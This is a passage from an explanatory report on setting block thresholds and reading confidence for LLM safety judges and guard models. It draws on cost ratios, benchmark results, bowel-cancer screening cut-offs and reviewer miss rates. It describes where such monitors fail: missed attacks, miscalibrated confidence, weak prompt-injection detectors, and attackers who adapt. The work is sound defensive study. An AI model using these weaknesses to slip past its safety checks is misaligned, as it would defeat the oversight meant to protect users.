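Conformal calibration keeps the false-alarm rate within a set limit on average over possible calibration samples. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) uses a stricter method that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. Neither guarantee holds if harmless traffic changes.

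An operator can set **a minimum catch rate** and accept whatever false alarms follow. The advantage is that this directly limits the share of attacks missed. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to judges that return only a yes-or-no verdict. These judges have no threshold to adjust, so the researchers searched for a system prompt that kept the miss rate below a ceiling with 90% confidence. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-5.4-mini passed 78% of harmless inputs under a 10% ceiling, 85% under 20% and 89% under 30%.

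By those figures, the judge blocked between 11% and 22% of harmless inputs, far too many for most services, even though the ceilings were loose. The imaginary judge is much better, but requiring it to catch 99% of attacks would still block 47,050 harmless requests a day. At a cost ratio of 50, that is almost as bad as having no judge.

**A minimum flag precision** suits flags that lead to human review or to a penalty such as a suspended account, because people stop trusting flags that are mostly wrong. But precision is an average over all flags. When half of the imaginary judge's flags are correct, a request right at the threshold has only a 9% chance of being an attack.

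Precision also depends on which harmless requests the judge receives. With attacks at 2% of cases, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured one detector's precision at 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A threshold chosen to meet a precision target may therefore have to change when the harmless requests change, even if the attack share and the attacks stay the same.

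An operator can also set the threshold to flag a fixed number of requests. If reviewers can handle 2,000 cases a day, the operator can send them the 2,000 highest-scoring requests. Provost and Fawcett describe this as making the best use of a fixed workforce. The rule makes less sense for automatic blocking. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that compete for a limited resource, such as intensive-care beds, from independent decisions. Blocks are independent, because refusing one request doesn't use up the capacity to refuse another.

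Any of these rules could be tuned to give 2.75 at today's attack share. The cost ratio each rule implies is a useful check on it. An operator who likes a 1% false-alarm ceiling but thinks 271 wrongful refusals are too many for one more caught attack should choose a lower ceiling.

### Comparing thresholds when costs are disputed

Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), to compare medical prediction models without first settling on a single cost ratio. For a safety judge, it is

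net benefit = attacks caught − (false alarms ÷ cost ratio).

Net benefit is measured in caught attacks. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold of 2.75 has a daily net benefit of 895 − 2,997 ÷ 50, or about 835, which is as good as catching 835 attacks with no false alarms. For a fixed attack share and cost ratio, the threshold with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. Blocking nothing has a net benefit of zero, so if a threshold's net benefit is negative, the service would be better off without the judge than with that threshold.

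| Cost ratio | Threshold 2.00 | Threshold 2.75 | Threshold 3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1,295 | 595 | 668 |
| 50 | 523 | 835 | 687 |
| 200 | 864 | 880 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 955 | 892 | 691 |

Among these three thresholds, 2.75 is best for every cost ratio from about 14 to 239, so two people who disagree about the ratio by a factor of ten could still agree on the threshold. If one thinks the ratio is 10 and the other thinks it is 1,000, the table shows that the person who favors 1,000 would lose 63 attacks' worth of benefit a day by accepting 2.75 instead of 2.00, while the person who favors 10 would lose 1,890 by accepting 2.00.

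Sometimes an operator has to choose a judge before anyone has decided on the costs. Flores and colleagues propose averaging each model's losses over the range of plausible cost ratios. Older scores such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of a model's probabilities) average over all possible ratios, including implausible ones.

### When a miss seems too terrible to price

A ratio of 50 may be reasonable for spam. But some attacks could help someone kill many people, and a natural objection is that no number of refused homework questions would be as bad as that. Some people think this way about their own health. In the study by Boone and colleagues, 25% of participants preferred the more sensitive cancer scan no matter how many false positives it produced.

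If a miss has infinite cost, the expected-cost rule is to block everything. Even a cost ratio of one million would put the imaginary service's threshold at 0.27, where it would refuse 39% of harmless requests and still miss about one attack every ten days. An operator who keeps the service running accepts some risk of a miss, so refusing to assign a cost to a miss doesn't remove the trade-off. Such refusals also aren't always final, since about a third of Boone's participants who at first refused to trade did so after seeing slides about the harms of false positives.

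An operator can set a ceiling on the miss rate, as Jawad and colleagues do, instead of assigning a cost to each miss. But it is hard to prove that the judge meets the ceiling. Under their statistical bound, an operator who wants 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% needs at least 230 sample attacks, and the judge has to catch all of them. A ceiling of 0.1% requires 2,302. Realistic examples of the most catastrophic attacks are scarce, so the ceiling is hardest to verify for those attacks. Jawad and colleagues add that their guarantee can fail if the mix of attacks changes, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the judge.

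Another reply is to use a range of cost ratios. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, a miss costs between $200 and $250, and the same classifier is best across both ranges. For the imaginary service, if the true ratio is anywhere from 25 to 100, the threshold of 2.75 costs at most 7% more than the best one. Using a range works less well for catastrophes, where cost estimates can differ by much more. If the true ratio is 500, keeping the threshold at 2.75 costs about 75% more than using the best one.

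The most practical reply is to set separate thresholds for different harms. With a single threshold, the operator has to use an average cost for all attacks, so spam and help with weapons are treated the same. Separate scores for each type of harm allow a much lower threshold for the worst ones, as with Elkan's large card payments. On a raw score, the threshold depends on the attack share multiplied by the cost ratio, so a harm that is a hundred times as costly but a hundredth as common gets almost the same threshold. False alarms also add up, so ten judges that each block 0.3% of harmless requests could together block up to 3%.

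### Thresholds tuned on benchmarks

Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes some measure on a benchmark. In doing so, they adopt the cost ratio implied by the measure and the attack share of the benchmark, whether or not they considered either.

Accuracy, for example, counts both kinds of mistake equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead sets thresholds for its guardrail classifiers with the Youden index, which maximizes the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the imaginary judge, the index gives a threshold of 2.00 at any attack share. In live traffic with 0.1% attacks, that threshold is best only if a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At the operator's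 ratio of 50, its mistakes do almost three times as much total harm as those at 2.75.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example. This threshold catches every harmful example already collected, but a single unusual or mislabelled example can determine its value. With 1,000 known attacks, the imaginary judge's lowest score would be around 0.76, and the service would block about 22% of harmless requests.

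F1 is a poor guide for a different reason. The threshold that maximizes it depends on the attack share, but not on how bad the operator thinks a missed attack is. For the imaginary judge, that threshold is about 2.0 on a half-and-half benchmark and about 3.58 in live traffic. The live-traffic threshold is right only if a missed attack is less than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Studies of real judges show the same problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for two fine-tuned guards was highest at thresholds around 0.1, well below the default of 0.5. That is a good reason to distrust the default, but not to adopt 0.1 on a service with a different attack share. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found its best F1 at a threshold of 0.60 on 970 prompts, about three-quarters of them harmful. It warns that, at an acceptable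 refusal rate, this threshold may not minimize the harmful answers users receive.

The best threshold can also vary by chance between training runs. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) five times with different random seeds. The threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. No threshold gave any of the detectors they trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on difficult harmless prompts from public sources. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the detectors don't separate attacks from these harmless prompts well enough.

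Choosing the weights by hand makes the costs explicit, but an operator still has to account for the attack share. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tuned a guardrail on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Its score gave a weight of 0.4 to the success rate of each kind of attack, 0.1 to a rate of bad outcomes on harmless prompts, and 0.1 to delay. If the rate for harmless prompts is treated as a false-alarm rate, the two attack rates together have eight times its weight. Because the weights apply to rates and not to numbers of requests, in traffic with 0.1% attacks they imply that one missed attack costs as much as about 8,000 false alarms.

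A benchmark is more useful as a source of catch rates at many thresholds. The operator can measure false-alarm rates at the same thresholds on the service's own harmless traffic, then use the live attack share and the chosen cost ratio to find the threshold with the lowest cost. *Gate AI* recalculates the threshold that would give the target false-alarm rate on each of its datasets and reports how much these thresholds differ, which helps anyone who wants to use one threshold everywhere. If the thresholds vary widely, a single one will block too many harmless requests from some sources and miss attacks from others that a different threshold would have caught.

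## How medical screening programmes set and change their cut-offs

Several countries screen for bowel cancer by posting people a stool-test kit. Their programmes must choose a cut-off for the result, much as the operator of a safety judge must choose a block threshold. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in the stool, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g). Programmes invite anyone whose result reaches the cut-off to have a colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel and removes any polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

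A positive result in bowel cancer screening leads only to a colonoscopy, which is a better test, so a false alarm does less harm than wrongly refusing a request to an LLM. But a colonoscopy is invasive, and a country can carry out only a limited number. Before choosing a cut-off, a programme has to estimate how many cancers each option would find and how many colonoscopies it would need. The Dutch did this with pilot studies and computer models before their national programme began in 2014.

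### What a programme monitors

| Screening measure | Definition | For the imaginary service at a threshold of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Positive results ÷ people tested | 0.39% of requests flagged |
| Flag precision | People with the disease ÷ people who had the colonoscopy | 23% |
| Detection rate | Cases found ÷ people tested | 0.9 attacks caught per 1,000 requests |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a negative test and before the next one | Missed attacks that come to light later, out of 105 a day |

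The detection rate is the number of cases found divided by the number of people tested. It equals the share of people with the disease multiplied by the catch rate, so it can rise when the disease becomes more common, even if the catch rate stays the same.

A screening programme has to follow people who tested negative to learn about the cases it missed. *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* describes how Dutch researchers link screening records to the national cancer registry and count cancers diagnosed in the 24 months after a negative test. This count takes years, whereas the share of positive tests is known as soon as a laboratory has measured the samples.

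### The Dutch programme raises its cut-off

The Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme started with a cut-off of 15 µg/g. Based on the pilots, planners expected 60% of invited people to take part and 6.4% of participants to test positive. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 71% took part and 10.6% of results were positive. The country had no spare colonoscopy capacity, so waiting times grew. In the middle of the year, the national public health institute raised the cut-off to 47 µg/g.

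| | Forecast at 15 µg/g | First half of 2014, 15 µg/g | Second half of 2014, 47 µg/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Flag precision | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 tested | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| False alarms per 100 tested | | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The observed rates are adjusted for age. Advanced adenomas are polyps that are large or have other high-risk features, and they are counted along with cancers in the precision figure. The change cut demand for colonoscopies by 37% and false alarms by 48%, but the detection rate also fell, by 23% for cancers and 33% for advanced adenomas.

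More disease than expected can't explain the first-half figures by itself. If the test had worked as it did in the pilots and more people had been ill, precision would have risen along with positivity, but it fell. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues note that the first people invited were older than average and that the programme used a different brand of test from the pilots. The manufacturers may also have changed the fluid in the collection device. An operator can make the same comparison when flags suddenly increase. If precision rises too, attacks have probably become more common, and if it falls, something has probably changed in the judge or the harmless traffic.

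Researchers compared three ways to reduce the need for colonoscopies: raising the cut-off, postponing screening for some age groups, and ending screening for older people. The last two would have prevented fewer deaths. Erasmus MC (2014), the Rotterdam medical centre that helped evaluate the programme, calculated that the need for colonoscopies had grown from 28,000 to 64,000 a year and also judged the higher cut-off the most efficient way to reduce it.

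One objection is that a programme shouldn't start without enough capacity for follow-up, and that it is unethical to raise the cut-off afterwards and find less disease. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues reply that capacity wasn't the only reason for the change, because the original cut-off had failed to give the balance of benefit and harm that the Dutch Health Council recommended. That is a fair defence, but the change had a drawback. Erasmus MC estimated that the unexpectedly high participation and positivity would have prevented about 300 more deaths a year.

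In the first half, the higher cut-off would have meant 6,433 fewer positive tests, but the programme would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas. Based on the published precision figures, there would have been about 5,100 fewer colonoscopies, of which 29% would have found a cancer or an advanced adenoma. The programme would therefore have avoided about 2.4 unnecessary colonoscopies for each finding it missed. People are tested again two years later, which gives the programme another chance to detect missed findings. Without that repeat test, the trade-off would seem poor.

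In *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) examined how much of what the first test missed was found by the second. They compared people first tested at a cut-off of 15 µg/g with people first tested at 47 µg/g. Everyone's second test used the higher cut-off.

| Cancers and advanced adenomas found per 1,000 people | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
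|---|---|---|---|
| First test at 15 µg/g | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| First test at 47 µg/g | 31.5 | 14.1 | 45.6 |

The second round narrowed the gap by about two-fifths. For cancers alone, the totals were 7.5 and 6.9 per 1,000, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for age. In the second round, doctors found a cancer or an advanced adenoma in 12% of the people who had scored between the two cut-offs, compared with 1.5% of everyone who had both tests at 47 µg/g.

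### England lowers its cut-off

In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced a change in the opposite direction, lowering the bowel screening cut-off from 120 to 80 µg/g. NHS England expects positive results to rise from around 2 in 100 people to 3 in 100, and screening colonoscopies to rise by 35%. It also expects to catch about 600 more bowel cancers early each year and, once the change is complete, to reduce deaths from the disease by about 6%. Eight screening services tried the lower cut-off first and found over 60 additional cancers.

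A smaller share of the extra positive results will turn out to be cancer than of the existing ones. At the old cut-off, 83,112 people were called back and 5,320 cancers were found, or about one for every 16 people, according to a training page from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports that modelling by the University of Sheffield predicted 36% more positives and 663 more cancers found a year. That is roughly one cancer for every 45 extra people called back. The model also predicted that 2,017 more high-risk polyps would be found, which doctors can remove before they become cancers.

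The committee had recommended a lower cut-off in 2018. England is phasing it in by March 2028 to give screening centres time to recruit staff. Scotland has used 80 µg/g from the start. The Dutch changed their cut-off because results didn't match the plan, and England is lowering its own to find more disease as it expands its workforce. Neither change was a response to bowel cancer becoming more or less common.

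### Human readers miss more when targets are rare

A service that sends flagged requests to human reviewers also depends on the reviewers' thresholds, which can shift as the share of true cases they see changes. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, now called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

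Trained readers also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

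Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People distinguished rare targets from other items about as well as common ones, but they needed more evidence before reporting a rare target, which corresponds to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve. The true shift may be smaller than the average because small studies reported the largest shifts, which may indicate publication bias. At least one experiment, reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because its task was easy.

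For someone reviewing flagged requests, the share of true cases is the flag precision. Lowering the imaginary service's threshold from 2.75 to 2.00 would send its reviewers 82 more attacks a day, but the share of attacks in their queue would fall from 23% to 4%. Suppose the reviewers miss 12% of attacks at the old threshold. If seeing attacks less often raised their miss rate above about 19%, the service would stop fewer attacks than before, even though the judge flagged more of them.

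It's less clear that text reviewers would drift in this direction, because most of the evidence comes from visual search, and reading one request at a time is closer to classification. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who got no feedback widened a category as its true members became rare. People who got feedback on every answer became stricter, as in visual search. Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right could therefore start to mistake harmless requests for attacks.

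Rare types of attack may be missed even in a queue with many attacks. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

An operator can measure reviewers' misses by adding known attacks to the queue, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. Adding known cases can also reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real targets, without a significant rise in false alarms, when the researchers added displays that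 always contained a T and gave feedback only on those or on a short run of displays in which half had a T. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common.

The known cases have to resemble the real ones, though. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than the simpler remedy of having two people read each scan.

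### Catch rates and false-alarm rates also vary with prevalence

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that catch rates and false-alarm rates both tend to be higher where disease is more common. Their analysis was much larger than the medical review that Habibzadeh cites, covering 6,909 studies of medical tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

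Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence partly stands in for the mix of patients, so it need not cause these differences itself. Tests often work better on severe cases. A specialist clinic sees more sick people than a family doctor does, and its patients also tend to be sicker. Tests are also more likely to misclassify patients whose results fall near the cut-off, and the number of such patients varies from place to place.

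At the 15 µg/g cut-off, the Dutch programme found cancers or advanced adenomas in about 33 of every 1,000 people aged 65 and 44 of every 1,000 aged 76. If the catch rate and false-alarm rate had been the same at both ages, precision would have been higher in the older group. Precision was slightly lower, at about 40% compared with 43% in the younger group, so the false-alarm rate among people without these conditions must have been higher at 76.

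Suppose the imaginary judge's rates changed by Murad's odds ratios as attacks rose from 0.1% to 1% of requests. Its catch rate would rise from 89.5% to about 92.6%, but its false-alarm rate would double to 0.64%. Precision would be about 60%, instead of the 75% the operator would predict from fixed rates. These odds ratios come from medicine, and the effect may be quite different in size for a judge. Murad and colleagues also compared different studies, which can't show what happens in one place when prevalence changes. If one group suddenly sends many more of the same attacks, the harmless requests may not change at all. An operator should measure both rates again after a large change in the attack share.

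### What carries over to safety judges

Adding a second stage changes the best threshold for the first. Suppose the imaginary service sends flagged requests to reviewers who always decide correctly, and each review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal. A missed attack, which costs as much as 50 wrongful refusals, then costs as much as 500 reviews. Because a flag now leads to a review instead of a refusal, the best threshold falls from 2.75 to 2.17. The judge would catch 97% of attacks but flag about 15,800 requests a day, four times as many as before. As in the Netherlands, the threshold may depend on how many reviews the service can handle rather than on these costs. Some AI products use a second model for this stage, which lets them review more requests.

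Operators of LLM judges can audit negatives too, but they have to search for the misses. A cancer that the test misses will usually cause symptoms eventually and be recorded in a registry, whereas a successful attack may never be discovered. If reviewers at the imaginary service read passed requests at random, they would find about one attack in every 9,500 requests. But 82 of the 105 daily misses score between 2.00 and 2.75, a band that contains only 2% of passed traffic, and reviewers would find about one attack in every 240 requests there. The Dutch results for people just below the cut-off also suggest starting in that band. Some random checks are still necessary, because an attack that the judge fails to detect at all could get a very low score.

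Before the programme began, the Dutch wrote down the positivity, precision and waiting time they expected. They could act within months because they compared the results with those forecasts every week. An operator can likewise forecast flag rates and precision, and decide in advance how large a discrepancy should lead to a review of the threshold. At a million requests a day, a day or two of data may be enough to show that the flag rate has changed.

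Bowel screening is a poor guide to what happens after the threshold moves, because attackers can change their methods when a judge starts to block them, whereas tumours don't respond to a new cut-off. Screening programmes can also change slowly and accept some misses, because bowel cancer usually takes years to develop and most people come back for another test. A safety judge may have only one chance to stop an attack.

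## How a judge's stated confidence compares with its real error rate

In published tests, many models are wrong much more often than their stated confidence implies, so an operator who sets a block threshold of 0.9 on a judge's stated confidence may find that more than one block in ten is wrong. Even a judge whose confidence exactly matches its accuracy on a test set will have a different error rate on live traffic if the share of attacks there is different.

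### Three ways to measure confidence

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question. They measured confidence in three ways: the model's verbalized (stated) confidence, the token probability of its choice, and the agreement between repeated samples. For the third measure, they asked each question ten times with some randomness in the replies. The most common choice became the verdict, and the fraction of replies that gave it became the confidence, so seven votes out of ten meant 70%. This method takes ten calls to the model instead of one.

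### Calibration and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

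Ranking quality is a separate property. Confidence ranks errors well if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts and each get 80 right:

| Judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Y | 99% | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 89% | 50 | 30 |

Judge X has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find its 20 errors. Judge Y has a poor ECE of 0.5 × |1.00 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.89| = 0.15, yet all its errors are in the lower-confidence group. If people reviewed that group, none of the remaining 50 verdicts would be wrong. If they reviewed half of judge X's verdicts, about 10 of the other 50 would still be wrong. An operator with labelled traffic can correct judge Y's confidence scores, but no correction can make judge X's scores show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

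The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is one measure of how well a judge's confidence ranks its correct verdicts above its wrong ones. It averages the error rate among the most confident verdicts over every possible cut-off for "most confident", so lower is better. A block threshold relies on a closely related ranking, with attacks above harmless requests, and the ROC curve shows how well the judge does this.

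### Safety-Flag

The most direct comparison for safety judges comes from Safety-Flag, the benchmark by Hu described earlier. It combines seven public benchmarks covering toxic chat, hate speech, moral judgements, jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Each contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu ran six open general-purpose models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on these items and recorded a token probability and a stated confidence from 1 to 10 for each verdict. Hu also generated five answers per item to measure sampled agreement.

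| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AURC, stated | AURC, token | AURC, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.105 | 0.168 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.086 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.137 | 0.232 |
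| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.305 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.329 | 0.300 | 0.427 |

For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but token probability ranked errors better. A likely reason is that token probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which exaggerates confidence, but still differ slightly from item to item. A scale from 1 to 10 loses those small differences. An operator can correct calibration afterwards but not ranking, so token probability is the better choice for a threshold when it is available.

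The table also shows that ECE is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness. OLMo had the lowest ECE for stated confidence but missed more than half of the harmful items.

A judge's overall ECE can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama flagged almost everything with high confidence, so its token ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo had the opposite pattern, with 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so a judge's overall ECE there would be close to its ECE on harmless items. OLMo would therefore seem well calibrated, even though it would still miss most attacks like those in the benchmark.

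Some of these error rates depend on details of the prompt. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 tests, the swap changed whether the model's mistakes were mostly missing harmful items or mostly flagging harmless ones. On the moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items and flagging 3% of harmless ones to missing 2% and flagging 73%. An operator who changes a judge's prompt should therefore measure its error rates again.

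Hu also calculated which of the general-purpose models would be cheapest at different attack shares and cost ratios. Qwen2.5-32B usually won when both mistakes cost the same, OLMo won when no more than 5% of items were harmful, and Gemma won only when harmful items were both common and costly to miss. At the imaginary service's cost ratio of 50, OLMo would be cheapest at an attack share of 0.1%, and Qwen2.5-32B at 1%:

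| Daily cost for a million requests | 0.1% attacks | 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 124,950 | 367,520 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 190,160 | 227,640 |
| No blocking | 50,000 | 500,000 |

When only 0.1% of requests are attacks, though, blocking nothing would do less harm overall than using either model, because both raise so many false alarms. Live traffic probably contains fewer harmless requests that are hard to judge than these benchmarks do, so real false-alarm rates may be lower. An operator could also raise the threshold instead of accepting the model's own verdicts.

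### Guard models

Hu tested four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgements because guards aren't designed for that task. The guards flagged between 3.8% and 18.7% of harmless items, while the general-purpose models flagged an average of 32.9%. The guards' token ECE was between 0.076 and 0.178, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The two best-calibrated guards, WildGuard and Aegis, had each been trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

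*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found larger calibration errors using the token probabilities of nine guards on 12 public datasets. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on user requests, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on model replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%.

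ECE varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on AI systems. WildGuard showed the opposite pattern, with 33.8% on OpenAI's data and 6.3% on the HarmBench requests. For either guard, the same confidence goes with very different error rates on the two datasets, so no single correction could suit both.

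Liu and colleagues also gave each guard a blank space to classify. The probability assigned to "safe" ranged from 29.4% for one version of Aegis to 99.5% for WildGuard. A blank space contains no evidence of harm, so the guards evidently have very different baseline probabilities for "safe".

Newer guards have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE (0.0875). It also reports that Qwen3Guard made errors with more than 90% confidence at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard. These errors are the hardest to catch by reviewing low-confidence cases.

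### General-purpose judges and newer models

Most tests of more capable models involve tasks other than safety judging. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. ECE for stated confidence ranged from about 12% for the two best models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, to 74% for Mistral-Nemo. As in Safety-Flag, stated confidence was usually better calibrated, with a lower ECE than both token probability and repeated sampling for six of the eight models tested in all three ways. GPT-4o's ECE was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for token probability and 47% for repeated sampling. With repeated sampling, a model may give the same answer ten times only because it makes the same mistake each time.

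Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave 34% on average, but the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, and the true probability was 92%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. If safety judges share it, a test made up of obvious attacks and obviously harmless requests will make their confidence seem more trustworthy than it is on borderline requests.

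Some recent models are much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which were impossible to answer without inside knowledge. The main measure was the Brier score (mean squared error), where lower is better.

| Model | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
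| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, which matters because operators often choose small models as safety judges to save money and time. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, since Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older models.

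Results were less favorable for questions about the future. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 prediction-market questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident.

The most recent models with published figures are OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked them 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Fable 5 stated at least 90 for 97 answers, averaging 94.5, and 95% of those were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the accuracy of Fable 5's answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 fell to 89%, while their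 average confidence hardly changed. The test was small. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so both models' true accuracy may be higher.

The evidence on calibration in safety judging comes from older or smaller models. The newest general-purpose model in Safety-Flag, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, but Hu doesn't report its expected calibration error. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on attacks.

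### Why a few repeated numbers limit the threshold

When models state their confidence, they use only a few of the available numbers, a practical problem that no calibration measure shows. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidences stated by models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar pattern when judges rate the quality of text, with scores bunched near the top of the scale and many ties.

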